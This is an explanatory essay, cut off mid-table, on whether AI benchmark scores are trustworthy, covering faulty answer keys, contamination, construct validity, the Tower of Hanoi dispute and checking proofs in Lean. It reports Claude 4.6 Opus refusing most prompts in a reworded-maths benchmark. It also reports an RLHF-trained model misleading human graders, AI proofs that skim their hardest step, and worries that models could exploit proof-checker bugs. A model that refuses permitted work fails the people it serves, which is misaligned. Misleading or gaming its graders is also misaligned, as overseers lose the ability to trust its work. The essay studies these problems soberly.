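The method used to build Humanity's Last Exam tends to select questions with wrong answer keys. Its organizers kept questions that leading models got wrong, but a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is mistaken. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and a model solves 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the model failed and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. A better model would raise the share further, to 51% if it solved 95% of the sound questions.

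Review could have removed many of these errors, but experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the company combined a literature-searching agent with human experts. The literature supported about half the answers, around 20% depended on interpretation, and peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points). A conflict with a published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers can be wrong too.

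The exam's organizers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. On the health-focused questions they checked, expert disagreement rose to 25% when counted another way, so part of the gap with FutureHouse comes from differing definitions.

Physics benchmarks have been checked more closely. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible answers for 16 of 99 questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists at Yale and elsewhere review the 98 questions, out of 202, that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grading in four, and the model in eight.

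In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers couldn't reach a conclusion, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the exam is wrong.

Zhai and colleagues' results provide an estimate of the share of wrong keys that affected scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and by 10 points on the full text-only set. The changed questions must therefore make up about 26% of that set.

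| Source of the estimate | Questions | Share faulty | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | 29% | Published papers contradict the answer |
| The exam's organizers | Health-focused subset | 18% or 25% | Experts disagree with the answer |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Selected physics | 16% | The answer is wrong or physically impossible |
| Ansari and colleagues | Physics | At least 43% | Any defect in the question or answer |
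| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only, all subjects | About 26% | A repairable fault in the question or answer |

If 18% to 29% of the whole exam's keys were wrong, a perfect solver would score between 71% and 82%. A news digest reported a score of 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, close to the top of that range. That score is hard to reconcile with the 47.0% that Ansari and colleagues found for the same model on the physics questions with the original key. The model may do much better in other subjects, or the digest's figure may come from a different set-up. Either way, the gap between 80.3% and 100% is a poor measure of what the model can't do.

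### Repaired benchmarks

A corrected score can mislead too. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after their audit, but the second score covers only the 116 questions they kept. Removing 86 questions on which a model earned nothing would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to 82%. The removals are justified if those questions were faulty. But the physicists didn't check questions the model had got right at least once, so any wrong keys it happened to match remain, and 78.7% is probably a little high.

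The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, is better evidence. The auditors checked every problem, repaired 29 and removed only one. On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Across all six benchmarks in the audit, they attributed only 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model and nearly a third to faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

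Repairs can also introduce new mistakes. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that uses AI-written options meant to be wrong. They found that some of the new options were implausible and others were correct, which left some questions with more than one right answer.

Some corrections are debatable. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers must give the share of words that should be accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run such a system could reasonably defend the original.

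Zhai and colleagues also used leading models to help check the answers, which could bias the revised key towards those models' answers. Their results show little sign of such bias. The seven models in their table of scores stayed in the same order after the revision, except that one tie was broken, and Alibaba's own Qwen model gained about as much as the others.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

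For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. To make grading simple, they turned every answer into numbers that would be hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of the 50 in a single run, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

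The score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues counted GPT-6 Astra's answers to several other problems as errors when they didn't match the key. They then went back to the specialists, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Because the answers are numbers that are so hard to guess, this agreement is strong evidence that both are right.

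"Several" must mean at least two, so the specialists' first solutions were right on at most 48 of the 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra therefore did better than the specialists who wrote the problems, even though each was working in their own field. This is an unusual human baseline, because the specialists weren't sitting a test and may have taken less care than they would before publishing. But it is hard to think of anyone better placed to solve these problems.

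The one problem the model missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Its author started from the equation and so already knew the answer, but working back to it from the curve is hard. No other model solved the problem either, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the wording.

A human-written answer key works as a standard only while its author is clearly more reliable than the system under test. Suppose an author gets 5% of answers wrong, a model gets 40% wrong, and they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the key is wrong only 12% of the time, so it makes sense to trust it. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, the key is wrong in 72% of disagreements. Each disagreement is then a reason to recheck the key, and automatically marking the model wrong would usually be a mistake.

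Rechecking only the disagreements misses questions on which the author and the model make the same mistake. It also favours whichever model prompts the review, unless other models' disagreements get the same attention. For some mathematics, a computer-checked proof can replace the key, as in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), if someone has translated the problem correctly into formal language. Most of physics, biology and medicine has no such check, so specialists still have to settle the disagreements, and they may need days to assess an answer that cost $3.

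## Whether a higher score shows better reasoning

Suppose that a benchmark's answer key is sound, its human baseline comes from careful people, and a model scores 90% where people score 70%. The model has certainly done better on those questions. To conclude that it reasons better than those people, a reader has to accept four further claims:

1. The model would also do better on new questions of the same kind.
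2. It finds its answers by reasoning, without relying on memory or on cues in the questions.
3. People scored lower because they reason less well, and boredom, haste or an awkward format didn't cause the gap.
4. The model's advantage extends to other kinds of reasoning.

These claims can come apart. A pocket calculator beats people on any new sum, but nobody expects it to solve a logic puzzle.

### Construct validity

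Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they can't observe intelligence or a personality trait directly. They call such a quality a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about the construct it is supposed to measure.

Researchers can check whether a higher score shows better reasoning by comparing scores across tests. Models that do well on one mathematics test should also do well on others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on two mathematics tests should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If scores on all the tests agree equally well, they may reflect only a general skill at benchmarks. Researchers can also check whether the questions cover the whole ability, the tasks resemble real use, and the scores predict later performance.

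Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark designers handle these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to cut these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 for full review and filled in a questionnaire on each.

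| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability being tested | 78% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53% |
| A human baseline | 32% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of terms with no agreed meaning among researchers. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

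In the review's detailed count, 146 papers included a human baseline and 305 did not, so about two-thirds of the benchmarks provide no basis for saying that a model beat people. The two counts total six more than the 445 papers reviewed, perhaps because reviewers made two entries for some papers.

The reviewers also judged that the claims were consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Designers therefore seem to overstate their results less often than the other figures might suggest. Much of the problem probably comes from loose definitions and from readers who take "reasoning" in a title to mean reasoning in general.

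Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills out of the test, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused ones, check for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors, and justify the link between the test and the ability. The recommendation on representative questions matters for AIME. Students take this competition without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

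Bean and colleagues apply the same checks to GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more doubtful of it as evidence of "logical reasoning". The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer tests such as ARC-AGI-2 are better designed.

### Separating ability from other causes of a high score

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by one of the review's authors, looks for abilities in the scores themselves. It uses the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Its starting point is factor analysis, a method psychologists use on human test scores:

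*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* lists a model's scores on the tasks, and *f* lists its levels of a few hidden abilities. *L* gives the weight of each ability in each task, and *e* covers everything specific to one task, such as confusing wording. The thesis also assumes that abilities depend partly on the model's size (the logarithm of its number of parameters) and that scores rise along an S-curve as ability grows.

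The average correlation between scores on pairs of tasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 for a task about sports and one about who is lying. Discriminant validity requires such differences. After the thesis removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". With the thesis's two added assumptions, the analysis instead found three main abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is mostly simple counting and parsing, the second includes understanding sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third is keeping track of a situation over several steps. The thesis concludes that the apparent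 single general ability actually reflected model size.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. When the thesis used the S-curve but left size out, it found almost the same three abilities, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve therefore seems to have split up the general factor, with little effect from size. Larger models may also score higher because they reason better, so size isn't an alternative explanation to ability in the way that memorised answers are.

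The new method predicted scores better than an existing method on 12 of 19 left-out tasks, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. The thesis is good evidence that these tasks measure something in common, but it includes no human scores, so it doesn't show whether models have more of it than people.

### Contamination

A model may have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. If it has memorised a share *c* of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy *a*, its score is

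*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If people score 70% on a benchmark, a model that is no better than they are would need to have memorised two-thirds of the questions to score 90%, but only about 7% of them to score 72%. Contamination is therefore a much better explanation of narrow leads than of wide ones.

Balepur and colleagues searched the web for up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, then compared ten models' accuracy on the questions they found with accuracy on the rest. On MMLU, the models averaged 85% on questions that were online and 75% on the others. Balepur and colleagues conclude that contamination tends to raise scores.

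In the full results, however, the models did slightly worse on the questions that were online on eight of the twelve benchmarks. The MMLU gap could also arise if easy questions are more likely to end up on study websites. Removing every question found online lowered GPT-5's average from 87.8% to 87.0% and left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. But the automatic search missed many copies that human searchers found, so the true effect may be larger.

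*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people did better on the 2025 AIME, a yearly math exam, than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, so models were more likely to have trained on them. That may explain why models did better on the 2024 exam, but each AIME has only 15 questions, and the 2025 one may just have had more of the kind that models found hard.

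Contamination can also be indirect. Bean and colleagues note that when developers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, those methods gradually become tailored to it, even if no questions leak into the training data.

Neither form easily explains high scores on questions that developers never had. GPT-5.4 Pro did at least as well on the FrontierMath problems withheld from OpenAI as on those OpenAI had, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics calculations that specialists had not published.

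### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. One question studied by Balepur and colleagues offers a soda can alongside Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and pick the can for that reason. The first is a shortcut, but the second involves much of the reasoning the question was meant to test.

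Balepur and colleagues gave three models the answer options without the question, and asked them to choose the right option and guess the question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models together chose the right option 83% of the time. That share fell to 6% after the researchers excluded cases in which the guessed question matched the real one.

The 83% figure clearly overstates the problem, but the 6% figure may be too low. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so a model could have memorised a question and reproduced it from the answer options. Their method would count this as legitimate reasoning.

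Shortcuts were more common on some other benchmarks, appearing in 12% of questions on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues. But models on average scored no higher on questions with shortcuts than on those without, and removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking. Students also guess from the options, so shortcuts may raise the human baseline.

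Badly written questions distorted the results more. Models averaged 75% on questions with two or more writing faults and 84% on the others. Leaving out the faulty questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first. Scores on these benchmarks therefore partly reflect how well a model handles confusing wording.

### Reworded and renumbered problems

Someone who understands a problem about apples can solve the same problem about pears. Researchers apply this idea to models by changing a problem in ways that shouldn't affect the reasoning and checking whether accuracy falls.

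*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known test of this kind, turned GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, so that researchers could generate many versions of each. It also added an irrelevant sentence to some problems. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), these sentences reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and *GSM-Symbolic* concluded that models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

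*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces an earlier example of a word problem altered by adding an irrelevant fact. In the original, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the solver has to give Jessica's age now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The answer is still 24, but a language model that had solved the original got this version wrong.

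The added sentence implies that Claire's father was 14 when she was born. A careful person might stop and wonder whether they had misread the problem. Additions that don't affect the answer can still make a problem harder for people as well as models, so a fair comparison needs human scores on both versions.

Recent models do much better on tests like these. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems with changes such as new names and numbers. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points. This drop can't be compared directly with the 65% figure, which came from adding irrelevant sentences.

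*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered partly finished solutions, not the problems, by removing steps or adding unnecessary ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% or 99% with and without the changes. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 100% to 96% when the solutions had extra steps.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used harder problems and stranger changes. It altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways and measured the average loss of accuracy.

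| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, both small open-weight models, had done well on the original problems, so their losses are good evidence that a high AIME score can overstate what a small model understands. Claude 4.6 Opus refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its 52% mainly measures refusals and is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

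It was reasonable to say that many models of 2024 were merely matching patterns, but these results make that hard to argue about the leading models of 2026. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show what caused it. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* therefore examines the internals of models to find which components are responsible when an irrelevant sentence leads to a wrong answer.

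### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Four of the team had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move.

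Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255. Shojaee and colleagues called this an accuracy "collapse" and found it in all five reasoning models they tested. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped.

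In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests for the models' failures. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on impossible tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi, at about ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 disks but not 13. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid making the answer too long.

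When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution, several models solved the puzzle with 15 disks with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can work through the steps itself. They compare a model that writes a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration.

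The revised version of the Apple paper leaves out the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and the river puzzle with six or more pairs, but keeps the main conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the models reached their output limit. Lawsen's own calculation supports this, since it shows models reaching that limit only with well over eight disks.

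The collapse is weaker evidence of a basic limit than it appears, because a small, steady error rate is enough to produce it. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, however large the puzzle, will finish a Tower of Hanoi with five disks 73% of the time, one with eight disks 8% of the time, and one with ten disks almost never.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its output. That rules out unlucky sampling, but a model that always chooses its most likely move can still choose a wrong one. A steady error rate less easily explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

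In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out answer length as the obstacle, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together had trouble from four disks on, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

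Results on the river puzzle were very different. In tests limited to solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. Getting four or five pairs across with a boat that holds three was much harder for it, because those versions have far fewer solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

The critics were right about the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, and Apple's team was right that the models of 2025 made mistakes well within their length limits. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later used only eight disks or fewer, the range in which Apple's team had reported an almost complete collapse. These findings don't show that people reason better than the models. Most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves if they had to write them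 down without pegs or disks to look at. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested several times since.

### Performance and competence

Lawsen's main objection was that the tests couldn't distinguish a model that "cannot solve" a puzzle from one that can but doesn't write out every step. Since the 1960s, linguists have made a similar distinction between competence, which is what someone is able to do, and performance, which is what they actually do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the grammar.

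A benchmark score can understate the ability of a person or a model. The BIG-bench raters' poor arithmetic is probably an example, as are Claude 4.6 Opus's refusals on the altered AIME problems. A score can also overstate ability, such as when a model has memorised the answer or a person guesses well.

A mistake by either a person or a model can be a slip or a sign that they never understood. Someone who treats a person's mistake as a slip but a model's mistake as proof that it never understood will underrate models. It is also possible to overrate a model by assuming that, because it has a lawyer's exam score, it has the other abilities that usually go with that score in a lawyer.

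A fairer approach is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. If the obstacle alone caused the failure, the solver should now succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on the river puzzle once the impossible versions were removed, as did GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 once the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed the Tower of Hanoi even when it had to give only a few moves at a time, which suggests a real weakness. Testing people the same way would mean giving the BIG-bench raters more time and better pay.

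This approach has limits, because enough help can supply the missing ability. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi spares the model from writing out the moves, but it also does the work that Shojaee and colleagues wanted to observe. There is reason to forbid the program when studying unaided reasoning, but not when the goal is just to solve the puzzle. How to count refusals likewise depends on what is being claimed, because a refusal is weak evidence about competence but still leaves the user without an answer.

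### The case for taking high scores seriously

Most doubts about benchmarks apply only to some tests or models. Contamination affects public questions, shortcuts affect multiple-choice tests, and sensitivity to wording now mainly affects smaller models. Yet models have improved on almost every kind of test at once, including games they had never seen and research problems without published answers. A broad improvement in reasoning is a much simpler explanation for this than a separate flaw in each test, though the latter is possible in principle.

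Correlations between tests support the view that a higher score shows better reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports an average correlation of 0.64 and cites two earlier studies with averages of 0.56 across 34 tasks and 0.73 across another collection. Deveci and Ataman found that when a model improves on one benchmark, it usually improves on others that test the same type of reasoning. They objected that models scored low on new benchmarks, but this objection is weaker now that those scores have risen too.

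These correlations could come from better reasoning or from more memorised answers, and larger and newer models may have both because they have usually trained on more text. The correlations also compare models only with one another, so they could be just as high if every model were worse than every person.

Results outside benchmarks avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in the language Lean, so a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library,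 Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Contamination can't explain this result, because there was no earlier proof to memorise. Shortcuts can't explain it either, because the problem had no answer options and the checker accepts only valid steps. The proof is also strong evidence against the claim that language models can only imitate the look of an argument, because Claude, however it works internally, helped to produce a very long, correct argument that no person had found.

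Several other criticisms still apply. A proof has to succeed only once, so it doesn't show that a model would answer similar questions correctly every time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so the result is the joint work of a mathematician and a model. Nor does the proof show that any particular benchmark is sound. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still get part of its MMLU score from memorised questions.

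Mathematics may also be a special case, because models can check their work there and train on problems with definite answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, leading models still miscounted objects in pictures. A model can therefore reason better than people about proofs without doing so about diagrams.

The proof also doesn't change how the human scores should be interpreted. If the BIG-bench raters did badly on arithmetic because they hurried, a model's higher score was never good evidence that it reasoned better than they did, no matter how well later models reason.

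## How to evaluate models whose work human raters cannot judge

TheoPhysEval could settle disagreements between its physicists and a model because the physicists knew the problems well enough to recheck their own solutions. Not all graders can do this. Once a model is better at a task than its graders, their disagreement no longer shows that the model is wrong, and they may approve an answer only because they couldn't follow the argument.

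Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, illustrates this with chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked chess programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won games, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. This did little harm in chess, because programs can play each other and the rules decide who wins, but most work has no comparable rules for deciding which result is better.

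Medicine is a harder case. Suppose 1,000 scans include 50 cancers that radiologists can see and 10 that only a model can detect. If radiologists' labels are the answer key, a model that finds all 60 is marked as raising 10 false alarms, so only 83% of its warnings count as correct. A worse model that finds only the 50 visible cancers scores 100%. A hospital could discover the mistake by checking a year later which patients had fallen ill, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. If a model recommended an unfamiliar treatment, doctors would reject it and never learn whether it would have worked.

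Human raters can still judge some tasks that models do better than people, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a 200-digit number can still check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Work is hard for raters to judge when checking it takes nearly as much skill as doing it.

### What graders miss

Human raters already miss errors in work they are able to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of training that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. The training didn't make the model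 better at either task, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

Careful raters with a whole afternoon for each answer would probably have caught more of these errors, but a company that needs thousands of grades can't give them that long, so the time limit was fairly realistic. In a study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people also noticed fewer factual errors in answers written assertively.

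Experts do better, but they also struggle to check AI-written mathematics. First Proof tests models on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. After the first round, in February 2026, the organizers found that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. In the second round, referees repeatedly noticed that AI solutions covered the routine steps in meticulous detail and skimmed over the hardest one. Some solutions cited papers that didn't contain the result they needed. A grader who spot-checks such a proof will mostly see sound steps.

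### Machine-checked proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The theorem and its proof must both be written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, then accepts or rejects the whole proof. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, and the person running the check doesn't have to understand the proof.

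They do have to know what the kernel accepted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post written for mathematicians, lists four questions to ask first. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers for Alpöge's proof:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
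2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem proved.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

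The checks took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules and reports that one independent checker finished checking the full proof in under 28 minutes. The log also shows that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding a false assumption.

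The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, Breitner wrote a checker and formally proved that it can't accept a false proof. The Riemann proof passed that checker too, so it's now very unlikely that it was accepted because of a hidden bug.

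A wrong statement is a more realistic danger. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The lines look right, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This version is false, so nobody could prove it, and the mistake would probably be noticed. But if a benchmark asked models to prove or disprove the statement, a model could disprove it in a line and get credit for overturning a famous theorem.

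Longer definitions are harder to check. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

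Readers can also overestimate what a formal proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The code is still worth having, since three of the papers without any were later retracted because of a sign error.

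A proof checker does not measure whether a result is new or interesting. When Claude came across an unexpected result while working on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic had two mathematicians work out how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version. Proof checking also works for software if someone can write down exactly what the program should do.

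### Open problems and expert referees

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. Problems that ask for an object with particular properties suit automatic checking well, because finding the object may take years but testing it may take seconds. A success is convincing because no person had managed it before.

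Failures are much less informative than successes. Two models that solve nothing may differ greatly in ability, and nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, or even whether the object sought exists. A success can also make a model look more capable than it is, if the problem was obscure and few people had tried it.

First Proof avoids part of this difficulty by using problems with known but unpublished solutions. Nature described the second round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians contributed problems from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organizers tried several leading models on the candidate problems, and none of those models solved any of the ten in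 the final set. The organizers then ran four AI systems on their own cloud account, with a 24-hour limit and no human help.

Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, which were labeled with animal names to hide which system wrote each one. Each solution got at least two reports and one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to ask themselves if they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction themselves. They could not fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations.

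At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best was IMProofBench, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, with six or seven, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some solutions fell near the line between minor and major revisions, so even expert referees left some doubt. These June results are also well out of date, since Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis five months later.

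The referees' reports describe how the systems solved the problems, as well as giving the totals. One system solved a problem about random processes by a route that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's earlier paper, and several solutions copied its terminology and even its labels without citing it. A program that checks only the final answer would have missed both the different route and the uncited copying.

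Models can now write proofs faster than mathematicians can referee them. The 39 solutions needed at least 78 referee reports, which 30 people wrote mostly during a two-day meeting. At that rate, two reports on each of OpenAI's 722 papers would take about 550 specialists two days, or longer if the papers exceeded First Proof's 12-page limit.

### Consistency checks

Graders can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer, because if its answers contradict each other, at least one must be false. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it will not. The two should add up to 100%, but they total 120%. Whatever the true probability is, the two errors add up to at least 20 points, so at least one answer is off by 10 points or more.

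Someone who trusted both figures would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and pay $1, so the buyer would lose 20 cents whether or not the bill passes.

Testers can do this for many kinds of question. They need only a rule that connects the answers:

| Questions | Rule | Contradictory answers |
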